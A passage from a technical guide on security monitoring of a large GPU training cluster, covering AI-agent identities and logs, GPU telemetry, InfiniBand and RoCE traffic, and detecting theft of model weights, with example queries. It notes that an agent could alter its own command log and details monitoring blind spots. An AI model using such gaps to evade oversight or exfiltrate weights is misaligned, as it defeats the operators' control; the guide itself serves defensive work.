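1. The researcher logs in with a second factor and asks an identity service to start an agent for a named task.
2. The service creates an account, say agent-5521, with fewer rights than the researcher has and credentials that expire within hours.
3. It logs the agent's ID, the researcher, the task, the machine, and the start and expiry times.
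4. The agent uses its own account for SSH, Slurm and storage, so those records show agent-5521.
5. If the agent starts another agent, the service issues a new ID and logs which agent asked for it.

An analyst can trace an agent's actions back to a person if the logs identify both the agent and the researcher it acts for. For services that accept web tokens, the OAuth token-exchange standard provides a field named "act", which identifies the party acting on someone else's behalf and can hold a chain of several such parties. On Linux, the agent has to start through a proper login to its own account, because if it only switches accounts inside the researcher's session, its processes keep the researcher's login ID.

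Most agent software also logs the model's instructions and the commands it issued. This log helps explain why an agent ran a command, which process events can't. However, an agent could alter the log if it can write to the folder where the log is stored, so the collector should copy entries out as they appear and compare them with the process events. The comparison takes some capacity. If each of the 300 staff runs three agents that each start 5,000 commands a day, the agents add 9 GB of events a day, 15 times the volume from people.

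### The case against heavy monitoring

The law limits how much employers can monitor their staff. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a legal basis for monitoring and to collect no more data than the purpose needs. Employee consent rarely counts as that basis, since few people can freely refuse their employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether he had been notified beforehand. German works councils, which represent staff, have a say over any technical system that can monitor behavior or performance, which can include ordinary logging.

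US law is more permissive. Federal wiretap law allows monitoring with consent, which companies typically get through a notice. Some states, including New York, require written notice. NIST's control for recording sessions, reproduced in *AU-14 Session Audit*, still requires organizations to consult legal counsel.

The effect of recording on trust is harder to measure. A company that records everything may learn less about its staff, because researchers who expect someone to read every keystroke may move discussions to personal devices, where the company has no records. Staff who want to raise a safety concern with a lawyer or regulator may also hesitate to write it down.

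The recordings are also valuable to attackers because keystroke logs contain passwords and recorded root sessions show how the cluster works. Ninety days of administrator sessions take up 26 GB, which fits on a USB stick.

Limiting the scope of recording addresses much of this. DTEX's *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024) describes a product that collects metadata on everyone but captures screens and keystrokes only for users under focused observation. If five people are under observation, video in the example cluster falls from 216 GB a day to 3.6 GB. The choice of those five needs a written reason and approval from someone outside the security team, because otherwise the team could select anyone without justification.

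Access to recordings can require two people, such as an analyst and someone from the legal department, each with their own credential. The system should log every viewing. Everfox advertises unchangeable logs of what monitoring staff do inside its tool, so that others can oversee their work. A team can test this claim by asking one of the tool's administrators to try to delete an entry.

A cluster operator can keep login and privilege-change records for two years and delete session recordings after 30 days unless they are needed for an investigation. The decisive records in the Ding case were of transfers and logins, and were up to 19 months old. Such records are small and reveal little about a person's private life. Two years of login and privilege-change records for the example cluster take up 11 GB. An employer in the EU would find this split easier to defend than keeping everything for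 two years.

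## Reading GPU counters as security evidence

The operating system's records don't cover activity on the GPU. For example, process events show that `eval.py` started on node0713, but not whether it used the node's eight GPUs. The GPU driver reports memory use, power draw, error counts and other metrics. The tools described here are NVIDIA's, but *DCGM Metrics*, part of the manual for the cluster-setup toolkit Omnia, lists similar fields for AMD GPUs.

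### NVML and DCGM

The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) comes with the driver. Programs on the node call it to query a GPU, and the `nvidia-smi` command prints the results. NVIDIA built the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) on top of NVML to monitor whole clusters. A DCGM service on each node samples the GPUs at a set interval, and a companion program, DCGM Exporter, passes the values to Prometheus. DCGM also provides profiling metrics from hardware counters on the chip, which the service needs root access to read.

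The readings cover very different stretches of time:

| Reading | What one value covers |
|---|---|
| GPU utilization in `nvidia-smi` | Average over the last 1/6 to 1 second |
| PCIe traffic in `nvidia-smi` | Average over the last 20 milliseconds |
| DCGM profiling metrics | Average over the sampling interval, 1 second by default and 0.1 at the shortest |
| Clock speed | One instant |
| Power | One instant or the last second, with a new value about 10 times a second |

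A collector that runs `nvidia-smi` every 30 seconds therefore measures less than 0.1 percent of the traffic between a GPU and its server. DCGM's traffic fields average over the whole interval, so they suit an investigation better. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that the hardware counter for tensor operations (the matrix arithmetic that dominates training) averages over at most 30 seconds, so a longer collection interval loses data.

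Power readings are rougher. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang and Adámek, 2023) tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the power sensor on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 measures only 25 percent of the running time. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that NVIDIA has offered instantaneous readings since driver version 530. Either kind of reading can show that a GPU worked for ten minutes but may miss a burst of a few milliseconds.

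Sampling adds very little overhead to a running job. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a monitor that uses about 0.9 percent of one CPU core and has a negligible effect on the GPUs. The overhead was low enough that the university's IT staff allowed the monitor on a production cluster. Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Robroek and Tözün (2023) also measured negligible overhead under light and heavy training.

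NVIDIA's Nsight tools, which researchers use to tune their code, need the same hardware counters as DCGM's profiling, so someone has to pause that profiling first. The pause applies to every GPU on the node, and the profiling fields return blank values until it ends. An analyst who finds blanks should look for an Nsight process on that node at that time before suspecting anything worse. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) saw no such interference with GPM, a newer set of NVML functions that offers similar metrics.

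### What each group of fields can answer

| Group | Security question | Innocent causes of an odd reading |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | Did a reserved GPU compute, and did an unreserved one? | Loading data, waiting for other nodes, a notebook left open |
| Memory | Is something holding data on a GPU that no job has? | The driver's own reserve, a process that outlived its job |
| Power and clocks | Does the power draw fit the reported activity? | Power limits, heat |
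| PCIe and NVLink traffic | Did data the size of a model enter or leave the GPUs? | Checkpoint saves, restarts, normal exchange between GPUs |
| Memory errors | Is a program disturbing the memory? | Aging hardware |
| Driver fault codes | Did a GPU fail or drop out while someone was using it? | Bugs in research code, loose connections |
| Process list | Does every program on the GPU belong to a job? | Health checks, monitoring tools |
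| Firmware and driver versions | Did someone change the software that runs below the operating system? | Planned updates, a replaced GPU |

PCIe connects a GPU to its server, and NVLink connects GPUs directly to each other.

NVIDIA defines the utilization figure in `nvidia-smi` as the share of time during which at least one kernel, a program running on the GPU, was executing. The figure is therefore 100 percent even if a kernel keeps only one of an A100's 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) busy. DCGM's "SM activity" would be below 1 percent in that case because it averages over all SMs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* found that `nvidia-smi` also overstated utilization for real jobs, so SM activity is the better field to store.

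Power is useful evidence because a device outside the node can also measure it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. If the driver reports idle GPUs while the server's management controller reports several kilowatts, the driver's readings are wrong. A fault is the most likely explanation, but someone with root access on the node could also have falsified them.

### A reserved GPU that does nothing

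Slurm shows that the example job held eight GPUs for 35 minutes, which looks ordinary. DCGM sampled each GPU every 30 seconds, about 70 times in total, and SM activity was zero in every sample. The GPUs' memory was almost empty and the PCIe counters barely moved, so the 2 TB never reached the GPUs. That is strange for a job whose script is called `eval.sh`.

Idle GPUs are common, though. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) followed 14 H100s on two Kubernetes nodes for 18 days and found zero utilization in 99.7 percent of 336,226 samples. The GPUs held up to 79 GB in memory, mostly because an operator had loaded models and left them waiting for requests. Memory use distinguishes these GPUs from the idle ones in the example job, whose memory is empty.

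The GPU readings also help an analyst sort the 14 alerts a day left by the storage test. Ten of these are evaluations, which keep their GPUs busy, so putting alerts with idle GPUs first brings the four conversions and the example job to the top of the list. The other ten should stay on the list because a job can evaluate a model and send the model's files elsewhere in the same half hour, and only the byte count on the Ethernet port would show the transfer.

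### A process that no job accounts for

NVML can list the processes on a GPU with their process IDs and memory use. The operating system's control groups then link each process to a Slurm job. A process without a job may belong to an intruder, but it may also be a health check, an administrator's test or a process left over from a job that Slurm failed to kill.

According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the standard call lists only programs with an active compute context, which is an open session on the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU computing platform. It omits graphics programs. The collector should store the fuller list in `nvidia-smi` because it also includes graphics programs and type "O" processes, which use GPU resources in other ways.

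Short-lived processes can start and finish between two samples, but NVML's accounting mode keeps statistics on each compute process after it ends. The list of these records has a fixed length, new entries overwrite old ones, and an administrator can clear it, so the collector has to copy it regularly.

Sometimes GPU memory is in use when the process list is empty, because the driver reserves a little memory even without active work. On systems where the operating system manages the GPU's memory, pages may also stay allocated after a program exits.

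### A changed firmware version

NVML reports the versions of the driver and several pieces of firmware, including the VBIOS (the GPU board's startup code), the InfoROM (a small store of configuration data) and the firmware for the GSP, a processor on the GPU that does part of the driver's work. Malicious firmware would be serious because it survives reinstalling the operating system.

A daily inventory makes changes easy to find, since one GPU with a different version stands out among 8,192. An analyst compares the change with the maintenance tickets and the GPU's serial number. A new serial number means a technician swapped the board. A driver upgrade normally changes the GSP firmware too.

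The GPU reports its own firmware version, so altered firmware could report the old version number. An attestation report contains measurements of the firmware and is signed with a key inside the GPU. A verifier can detect altered firmware by comparing these measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. NVML can fetch the report on GPUs that support it.

### A burst of memory errors

Data-center GPUs use error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors but doesn't correct them. When a row of memory has an uncorrectable error or repeated correctable ones, the driver moves its contents to a spare row.

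In 2025, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack that can flip bits in an NVIDIA A6000's memory by rapidly accessing neighboring rows. A burst of memory errors is still far more likely to come from a failing chip. A failing chip produces errors on the same GPU whoever uses it, so if errors instead move with one account from GPU to GPU, that account's code is worth checking.

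NVML keeps two sets of error counts. The "volatile" count resets to zero when the driver reloads, and root can reset it at any time. The "aggregate" count lasts for the life of the GPU, and according to NVIDIA, `nvidia-smi` can't clear it on GPUs from the Ampere generation (2020) onward. The collector should store both, because a volatile count that falls without a driver reload means someone reset it.

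### Finding the user behind a reading

Like other metrics, these fields don't identify the user. A sample has a time, a node and a GPU number, and the process list adds a process ID and a name, usually `python3`. The values also don't show which code ran. NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes the metrics as "interval averages, not a kernel trace."

The scheduler supplies the user. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) did this on a large academic cluster by matching per-second samples to Slurm's records by time and assigned GPU. The same join also finds GPUs that were busy while nobody had reserved them:

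```sql
SELECT g.sampled_at, g.node, g.gpu, g.sm_active
FROM gpu_samples g
WHERE g.sm_active > 0.05
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM job_nodes n
    WHERE n.node = g.node
      AND n.started <= g.sampled_at
      AND COALESCE(n.ended, CURRENT_TIMESTAMP) >= g.sampled_at);
```

The `job_nodes` table has one row for each node of each job. Slurm abbreviates node lists, as in `node[0001-1024]`, and `scontrol show hostnames` expands them. The query's false alarms come mostly from health checks between jobs and from samples near the start or end of a job, when the clocks disagree by a few seconds.

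Joining by node is enough if each job has its nodes to itself. If two jobs share a node, the analyst also needs to know which GPUs each one had, but Slurm's accounting stores only how many. DCGM Exporter can attach the job ID to each GPU's metrics if a prolog script writes the assignment to a file when the job starts. NVIDIA describes using this feature to trace idle GPUs to the jobs that held them.

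Some sites store a summary of GPU use in Slurm's job record. *OmniPilot* (2026) found one for about 92 percent of the jobs in its cluster. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 580 jobs a day without a summary, so the raw samples are still necessary.

### When the telemetry stops

*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) studies GPUs that vanish from the monitoring data at the GWDG, a research computing center in Göttingen, Germany. The center's incident list for January 2025 to early February 2026 contains 69 GPU incidents, 15 of them with complete telemetry. The paper concentrates on the seven incidents in which GPUs had "fallen off the bus" (fault code 79). The five of these with complete data happened on just two nodes.

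The incident list gave only dates, so the time of each failure was taken as the point when Prometheus began to receive fewer values from the node. In all five cases, some or all of the GPU metrics disappeared at that point or immediately afterwards. This is partly a result of the method, since the drop in values defines the time of failure. Temperature, power and the other readings showed no stable warning sign beforehand, which is more informative. However, the data had only one value every ten minutes, so a warning sign that lasted a minute or two could have been missed.

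The study also tested whether monitoring data, such as the number of values per collection, improves early warning. It used 353 days of data from seven nodes with 28 GPUs and let each detection method flag 1 percent of the time windows. With GPU data alone, the Isolation Forest method gave an average of 20 minutes' warning. Adding the monitoring and operating-system data raised the average to 70 minutes, though the median was only 15. The events in this test were unusual temperature patterns, so the figures don't show how early anyone could predict a GPU falling off the bus.

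For a security team, the most useful case is from 12 June 2025. The node's health check ran every 30 minutes, but it noticed the lost GPU many hours after the metrics had disappeared. The exporter can also keep answering normally while it leaves out the missing GPU, so an alert for unreachable exporters doesn't fire. Two Prometheus queries cover the gap on nodes with eight GPUs:

```
count by (instance) (DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_TEMP) < 8
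up{job="dcgm"} unless on (instance) DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_TEMP
```

The first query finds nodes that report only some of their GPUs. It returns nothing for nodes that report none, so the second query finds those. Neither query finds a node that someone has removed from Prometheus's list of targets, but a daily comparison of that list with Slurm's list of nodes does.

At the failure rate of Lablup's cluster, the example cluster would have about five failures a day, and not all of them would interrupt the telemetry. Most gaps will therefore be hardware trouble, and the other records usually show which ones aren't:

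| What stopped | What to check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU's metrics | Code 79 in the kernel log | Lost connection to the GPU |
| Profiling fields only | Nsight in the process events | A researcher tuning code |
| All GPU metrics, while the node still sends traffic | Process events for a stopped service, administrator sessions | A crashed exporter, or someone who turned it off |
| Everything from the node | Power and restart records on the management controller | A crash or reboot |

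The third row deserves the most attention, especially if a job was running at the time. If an intruder may have had root on the node, a fault code in its kernel log isn't proof of a hardware fault. On many servers, the management controller keeps its own list of attached GPUs, which provides an independent check. In the example, node0713 sent all its GPU metrics without a break from 02:08 to 02:44, so there is no sign that anyone interfered with the monitoring.

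### Tracing the code that runs on a GPU

A program runs work on the GPU by launching kernels through the driver. A tracing tool records each launch with the kernel's name, the time and the process that requested it. These records are the GPU counterpart of process-start logs, and they provide details that the counters lack.

Ted Gould, who is building a threat-detection product for GPUs, recommended in a 2026 talk at the Southern California Linux Expo (SCALE) that operators monitor GPUs while jobs run and keep a tamper-evident trail of every GPU operation. The talk includes no measurements of the overhead this would add.

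Logging every kernel launch could take a lot of storage. If each GPU in the example cluster launched 1,000 kernels a second, the cluster would log about 700 billion launches a day. At 100 bytes each, those records would fill 71 TB, nearly as much as the training run writes in checkpoints. A list of the distinct kernels in each job, with a count for each, would be far smaller and would still show when a job ran a new kernel.

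*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a lab attack that launch records can catch. A malicious Python library changed a small model's weights directly in GPU memory, so that the model gave a different answer to the same question. The checkpoint on disk stayed the same, and the library opened no files to make the change. The only trace was a batch of extra kernel launches. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a GPU security sensor. The company claims that the sensor ties every launch to the Python code that issued it. A buyer should test that claim on a real training job and measure how much the sensor slows the job.

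Nsight also records launches, but it is meant for developers to use in short sessions. The eBPF sensors that record process starts can also attach to functions in a shared library, and Meta's open-source Strobelight project includes a profiler that traces CUDA launches this way. Some programs have the CUDA runtime library compiled into them, so a sensor attached to the shared copy misses their launches, but one attached to the driver's own library, `libcuda.so`, records them.

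Tracing kernel launches would add little in the example case. The job launched no kernels, which is consistent with the idle counters, and the copying went through the node's CPU and network card.

### Confidential-computing mode

Confidential computing protects a program from the operator of the machine it runs on. On NVIDIA GPUs that support it, starting with the H100, the GPU is assigned to a virtual machine with encrypted memory, and data travels between the two encrypted.

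Confidential computing mode turns off the GPU's performance counters because they could leak information about the protected work. This makes DCGM's profiling metrics, including SM activity and traffic, unavailable. The driver can still report basic readings such as memory use, and NVML has a separate query for protected memory. But the driver runs inside the virtual machine, so the virtual machine's owner controls what it reports, and monitoring software on the host gets nothing from it.

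If the same company runs the cluster and the training jobs, it can build its collector into the virtual machine image. Otherwise the operator has to rely on the scheduler's records, the management controller's power readings and the switches' byte counts. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that turns the counters back on but removes the protection, so a production GPU in that mode is worth an alert.

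## Watching InfiniBand and RoCE traffic

Host firewalls filter packets that pass through the operating system's kernel, and packet-capture programs such as tcpdump and Wireshark get their copies from the kernel. With RDMA, a program needs the kernel only to open a connection and register memory. It then places each transfer request directly in a queue on the network card, and the card moves the data. The firewall has nothing to filter, and the capture program usually has nothing to copy.

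There is also too much traffic to capture in full. Each node in the example cluster can send 3.2 Tbit/s over its eight fabric ports, or about 3.3 Pbit/s for all 1,024 nodes. One second of that traffic is 410 TB, more than the training run writes in checkpoints in four days.

Capture on the host fails at far lower speeds. For *InfiniBand Network Monitoring*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Hintze (2021) sent traffic between two servers and counted the packets each tool lost. At 1 Gbit/s, Wireshark lost 3 percent and tcpdump 7 percent. At 25 Gbit/s, less than 1 percent of what an example node can send, Wireshark lost 90 percent and tcpdump 71 percent. When tcpdump ran on the network card's own processor, it lost more than 98 percent even at 1 Gbit/s.

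Flow records, which summarize each connection instead of copying its packets, missed far fewer packets. Hintze had the card export one every 30 seconds, and the collector missed 1.3 to 2.6 percent of the packets at speeds up to 25 Gbit/s. The test traffic was ordinary TCP/IP, so the results show how quickly capture tools fall behind but not how well flow records would cover RDMA.

### What the team can collect

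| Source | Resolution | What it identifies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port counters | Exact byte totals, read every 20 to 60 seconds | The port, and so the node | The other end of the transfer |
| Packet samples | One packet in 100,000 or fewer | Both addresses | Small transfers |
| Flow records | One per connection, about every 30 seconds | Both addresses and the bytes | RDMA details, on many switches |
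| Congestion notifications | Counts per port | A port where too much traffic meets | Who caused it |
| Subnet manager log | One entry per event | The device, port or partition | The amount of data |
| Counters on a DPU | Like port counters | Traffic through that card | Traffic through the node's other cards |

None of these sources contains a user name, so the analyst has to match them to Slurm's records, as with the GPU metrics.

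### Port counters

NVIDIA labels InfiniBand's main traffic counters "in bytes", but they count in units of four bytes, so a 2 TB transfer raises a counter by 500 billion. A collector that records the raw number as bytes understates the traffic by a factor of four.

The counters are cumulative, so slow polling still captures the size of a transfer, but not its timing. An example node could send the whole 2 TB model to another node in 5 seconds over its eight fabric ports. A collector that reads the counters once a minute would record all 2 TB, but as an average of 33 GB/s over that minute.

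In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) describe the monitoring of an 800-GPU RoCE cluster in Japan. They warn that 60-second readings smooth out the short bursts of training traffic. They also couldn't attribute the switches' combined totals to one job, because another job, running on six nodes, was using the same group of switches. For a security team, the useful counter is the one on the port that leads to a single node.

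Even without knowing the other end of a transfer, the team can set a simple alert for any single-node job that moves more than 100 GB over the fabric. Such a job exchanges data between its GPUs over NVLink and has little reason to use the fabric. In Konishi and colleagues' cluster, 77 percent of jobs ran on a single node. At that share, about 5,500 of the example cluster's 7,200 daily jobs should barely change the fabric counters. The alert works only if storage has its own network, as in the example cluster. Otherwise every checkpoint read triggers it.

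The example job passes this check, because its 2 TB used the storage and Ethernet ports and the fabric counters barely moved.

### Packet samples and flow records

Many Ethernet switches can copy a small random share of packets to a collector, commonly using the sFlow protocol. This works for RoCE traffic, but InfiniBand switches generally have no equivalent.

If a switch samples each packet with probability p, the chance that it samples at least one of a transfer's n packets is

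1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a sampling rate of 1 in 100,000, p is 0.00001. Copying 2 TB in 4,096-byte packets takes about 488 million packets and yields about 4,900 samples. A 1 MB transfer takes 244 packets, so the switch has about a 0.24 percent chance of sampling any of them. The table also gives results for 1 in 400,000, which NVIDIA's *Monitoring System Statistics and Network Traffic with sFlow* lists as the default for 400 Gbit/s ports in its Cumulus Linux switch software.

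| Transfer | Seen at 1 in 100,000 | Seen at 1 in 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 0.24% | 0.06% |
| 100 MB | 22% | 6% |
| 1 GB | 91% | 46% |
| 10 GB | Practically always | 99.8% |
| 2 TB | About 4,900 samples | About 1,200 samples |

Sampling will catch copied weights but not an intruder's commands, which may take only a few packets. It also gives a fair estimate of a transfer's size, with a relative error of roughly one divided by the square root of the number of samples, or about 1.4 percent for 4,900 samples.

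The sampling rate is limited because Cumulus Linux sends at most 16,384 samples a second per switch. A 51.2 Tbit/s switch, the size Konishi and colleagues use, forwards about 1.56 billion 4,096-byte packets a second at full load. Sampling 1 in 100,000 of them produces 15,625 samples a second, just under the limit. With denser sampling or smaller packets, the switch would drop samples when the fabric is busiest.

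sFlow is off by default in Cumulus Linux, which samples packets only as they enter a switch. A packet that crosses three switches gets three chances of selection, so a collector that adds up samples from all switches can count the same transfer three times. Adding up only the samples from ports that lead to nodes avoids this.

By default, a sample on a Nokia switch holds the first 256 bytes of the packet, which include the addresses, the RDMA headers and a fragment of the data. Phaal (2018), a developer of the sFlow-RT collector, showed how to pick out RoCE version 2 traffic by its port number, 4791, and group the samples by source and destination.

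Flow records from switches often lack RDMA details. IPFIX, the standard format for exporting these records, has no fields for RoCE version 2. *Export of RoCEv2 BTH Using IPFIX* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes adding the type of operation, the partition key and the queue pair numbers. The type of operation would show whether one node read another's memory or wrote to it. The proposal is an early draft that expires on 31 August 2026, and reading the extra fields may slow the switch, according to the draft. Arista, a switch maker, announced its own RoCE-aware flow records, based on sampled packets, in April 2026.

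A queue pair is the numbered endpoint of an RDMA connection. On Linux, the command `rdma resource show qp` lists the process that owns each one. If every node saves that list once a minute, an analyst can trace a flow record that includes queue pair numbers to a process and then to a job. The lists may miss connections that last only a few seconds.

### The subnet manager's log

An InfiniBand network needs a subnet manager, a program that gives every device its address and routes. It also sets up partitions, which are groups of ports that may exchange data with each other. According to NVIDIA, a node can't choose its own partition, and a program can use only the partitions that the subnet manager has assigned to its port. Every legitimate partition change therefore goes through the subnet manager, which makes its log valuable.

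NVIDIA's management software for InfiniBand, Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), collects these events. For each type, an operator can choose whether UFM writes a log entry and whether it raises an alarm, as NVIDIA's *Threshold Crossing Events Reference* explains. Several of the defaults don't suit a security team:

| Event | What it means | Log | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GID address in service | A device's address has appeared on the fabric | Yes | No |
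| Bad P_Key | A packet had the wrong partition key | Yes | No |
| SGID spoofed | A port used a source address that isn't its own | Yes | Yes |
| Unallowed SM detected | An unapproved machine ran a subnet manager | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicated node GUID | Two devices have the same hardware identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Cable in a new location | Someone moved a cable | Yes | No |
| SM state change | A subnet manager changed its role | No | Yes |

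The gap in the last row is the easiest to overlook because the alarm appears on a screen, but the event log that the SIEM collects has no entry unless the operator turns logging on. NVIDIA has also added UFM events for assigning a device to a partition and removing it. Those belong in the SIEM too, where an analyst can check each one against a change ticket.

If every new address raised an alarm, most alarms would come from returning hardware. The example cluster has five node failures a day and eight ports per node, so restarts alone would raise about 40 alarms a day. Checking each address against an inventory limits the alarms to unknown addresses.

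The subnet manager can also refuse unknown devices. An administrator lists the expected devices and ports in a topology file, and according to NVIDIA, the fabric then denies a connection to anything that doesn't match. Someone may have to update the file each time hardware is replaced. Konishi and colleagues needed three hardware replacements in three months on 100 nodes, so the example cluster might need about 30 in the same period, which seems a reasonable amount of work.

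NVIDIA calls spoofing a hardware identifier "nearly impossible" because the identifier is built into the device. UFM still has an event for duplicate identifiers, so the inventory should also record the switch port and cable.

According to NVIDIA's security guidelines, InfiniBand keys work as access tokens and play no part in cryptographic operations, although NVIDIA claims elsewhere that partitions separate customers "cryptographically and logically". *Vulnerability Assessment of InfiniBand Networking* traces the lack of packet encryption to the original design, which assumed a data center cut off from the internet. Someone with access to a cable could therefore read unencrypted traffic, so the cable events deserve an alarm.

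Partition errors are useful only if the cluster is divided into partitions. UFM's two security profiles for clouds that serve several customers include isolation by partition key, but its General profile, for a cluster with one owner, has only a basic configuration. If all 1,024 nodes in the example cluster share one partition, traffic between two unrelated jobs causes no error. Giving each group of jobs with access to the weights its own partition would cause such traffic to be logged.

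Switches count the packets they drop because of a wrong partition key, and UFM raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. NVIDIA lists this threshold as 1 in one of its event lists but as 200 in its manual for version 4.18.4 of the UFM appliance. At 200, a short probe would not trigger an alarm, so the operator should check the value in use.

RoCE has no subnet manager. The nearest equivalents are the switches' link-up logs, their MAC address tables, and the record of configuration changes. On a rented InfiniBand or RoCE cluster, the customer often can't reach the management side, as Crusoe's *FAQ InfiniBand Traffic Monitoring in Virtual Machines* acknowledges.

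### Congestion notifications and DPU counters

When a queue in a RoCE switch grows too long, the switch marks packets, and the receiver signals the sender to slow down. Konishi and colleagues set marking to begin when the queue reaches 2 MB. InfiniBand instead limits how much data a sender may have in transit, and its ports record how long they had data to send but had to wait.

These counts are weak evidence, because training itself causes plenty of congestion. They can support a finding from another source, for example by showing that a large copy slowed a training job at the same moment. Konishi and colleagues didn't collect them, so they couldn't tell whether congestion explained the bandwidth they measured.

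A DPU counts traffic where the host can't alter the counts. NVIDIA says its latest DPU can enforce network rules at up to 800 Gbit/s, a quarter of an example node's fabric bandwidth. In many GPU servers, the DPU serves the storage and management networks, while ordinary network cards serve the fabric. On such a node, the DPU's counters would cover both paths the example job used but none of the traffic between GPUs.

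### Normal training traffic and deviations from it

The GPUs in a training job exchange results at nearly the same time and in the same order in every iteration. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable only in total. Training traffic comes in bursts but is predictable even in detail. *HyGra* (2026) divides it into alternating steady and unsteady phases.

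In a recording of a real training run on 256 GPUs, *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) counted 65,870 cases in which transfers competed for the same links. Of these, 1,488 were distinct, so about 98 percent were repeats.

These papers are about network design and simulation, so they are limited evidence for an alert that learns this rhythm and flags anything else. Regular traffic within a run also doesn't mean that different runs look alike. Konishi and colleagues compared two legitimate jobs. In one, all eight ports of the busiest node peaked at about 22.6 GB/s, while in the other, six reached about 18.9 GB/s and two reached only 8 GB/s. An alert for uneven ports would have flagged the second job.

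Simple rules look like a better start. A training job's traffic stays among its own nodes, so the team can look for traffic between nodes that don't share a job. On RoCE, the query needs only the sampled flows and Slurm's node lists:

```sql
SELECT f.seen_at, f.src_node, f.dst_node, f.est_bytes
FROM fabric_flows f
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM job_nodes a
  JOIN job_nodes b ON b.sluid = a.sluid
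  WHERE a.node = f.src_node AND b.node = f.dst_node
    AND a.started <= f.seen_at
    AND COALESCE(a.ended, CURRENT_TIMESTAMP) >= f.seen_at);
```

One sample is enough for a match, so with 1 in 100,000 packets sampled, the query detects a 1 GB transfer between jobs 91 percent of the time. False alarms come from health checks, services shared by several jobs, and reinforcement learning, where a training job may send new weights to a separate job that generates text. Approved pairs of jobs can go on an allowlist.

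A single event is enough to detect an unknown device or an unplanned partition change, so neither requires traffic analysis. Either can still have an ordinary cause. One of the 21 faults that Konishi and colleagues logged in three months, for example, was a wrong IP address on a maintenance node.

### How little research there is on detection

Little research has been published on detecting intruders in RDMA traffic. Schmitt and colleagues remarked that the security community hadn't taken an interest in InfiniBand. Hintze's trials measured packet loss, which must be low for detection to work, but they didn't test detection itself.

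*RoCE BALBOA* (2025) describes an experimental network card that inspects packets before they reach the host's memory. A small machine-learning model on the card marks packets that may contain part of a malicious program. This could help against an attacker who takes over an RDMA connection to plant code, but it wouldn't help much against the theft of weights, because weights are blocks of numbers like the rest of the traffic.

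Any such detector also needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. A busy 400 Gbit/s port carries about 12 million packets of 4,096 bytes a second, so a detector that wrongly flagged one packet in a million would raise 12 false alarms a second on that port alone. Buyers should first ask for the false-alarm rate on real training traffic.

### Watching the link to the outside

A thief has to move the weights out of the cluster over its external line, which in the example cluster carries 10 Gbit/s, about 1/330,000 of the fabric's total bandwidth. Hintze's flow records missed less than 3 percent of packets at speeds in this range, so the team can record every flow on that line instead of sampling.

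The smaller bandwidth also gives the team time:

| Path | Speed | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| All eight fabric ports | 3.2 Tbit/s | 5 seconds |
| One fabric port | 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds |
| External line | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| External traffic capped per node | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours |

Suppose the team raises an alert when a compute node sends 100 GB outside in a day. In the example, the transfer began at 02:12:30 and reaches 100 GB after 80 seconds. With flow records every 30 seconds, the alert arrives by about 02:14:20, and the copy can't finish before 02:39. That leaves roughly 25 minutes to cut the connection, which is little time if the analyst was asleep.

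With a cap of 1 Gbit/s per node, the alert comes after about 14 minutes and leaves more than four hours to respond. The cap causes little disruption, since compute nodes rarely need to send much outside and staff can move large files through the data transfer nodes. Some clusters already have hardware that comes close to this limit. For example, each node in Konishi and colleagues' cluster has a single 1 Gbit/s management port beside its eight fabric ports.

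The 100 GB threshold is an assumption, and a team should set its own after collecting a few weeks of records. That threshold should stay well below the smallest copy worth stealing. For the example model, that could be 500 GB, the size of the weights at 4 bits per parameter. A daily limit would miss a 2 TB copy spread over a month at about 67 GB a day, so the team also needs a 30-day total for each account and destination.

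Total traffic on the line would be a poor signal of theft, because a full 10 Gbit/s line carries 108 TB a day and the stolen copy is less than 2 percent of that. If the cluster also copies its checkpoints to an outside cloud, those transfers would hide the theft in the total, so they should have their own route with a fixed list of destinations.

The addresses in a flow record don't always identify the source or destination. If the nodes share one public address, a record made outside the gateway shows only the gateway, so the team has to collect records on the inside or keep the gateway's translation log. If the destination is a large cloud storage service, the address belongs to the provider and doesn't show whose bucket received the data. A proxy log that includes the bucket name shows where the data went, and a network rule that allows only the company's own buckets blocks transfers to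 any others.

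## Telling what a job is doing from its resource use

Users declare roughly what a job is for through its name, the project it is billed to or the purpose on an access request. The example job's script was called `eval.sh`, but the job left its GPUs idle. A security team can compare every job's resource use with its declared purpose in the same way, because training, inference, cryptocurrency mining and scientific codes use the hardware differently.

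### Typical patterns

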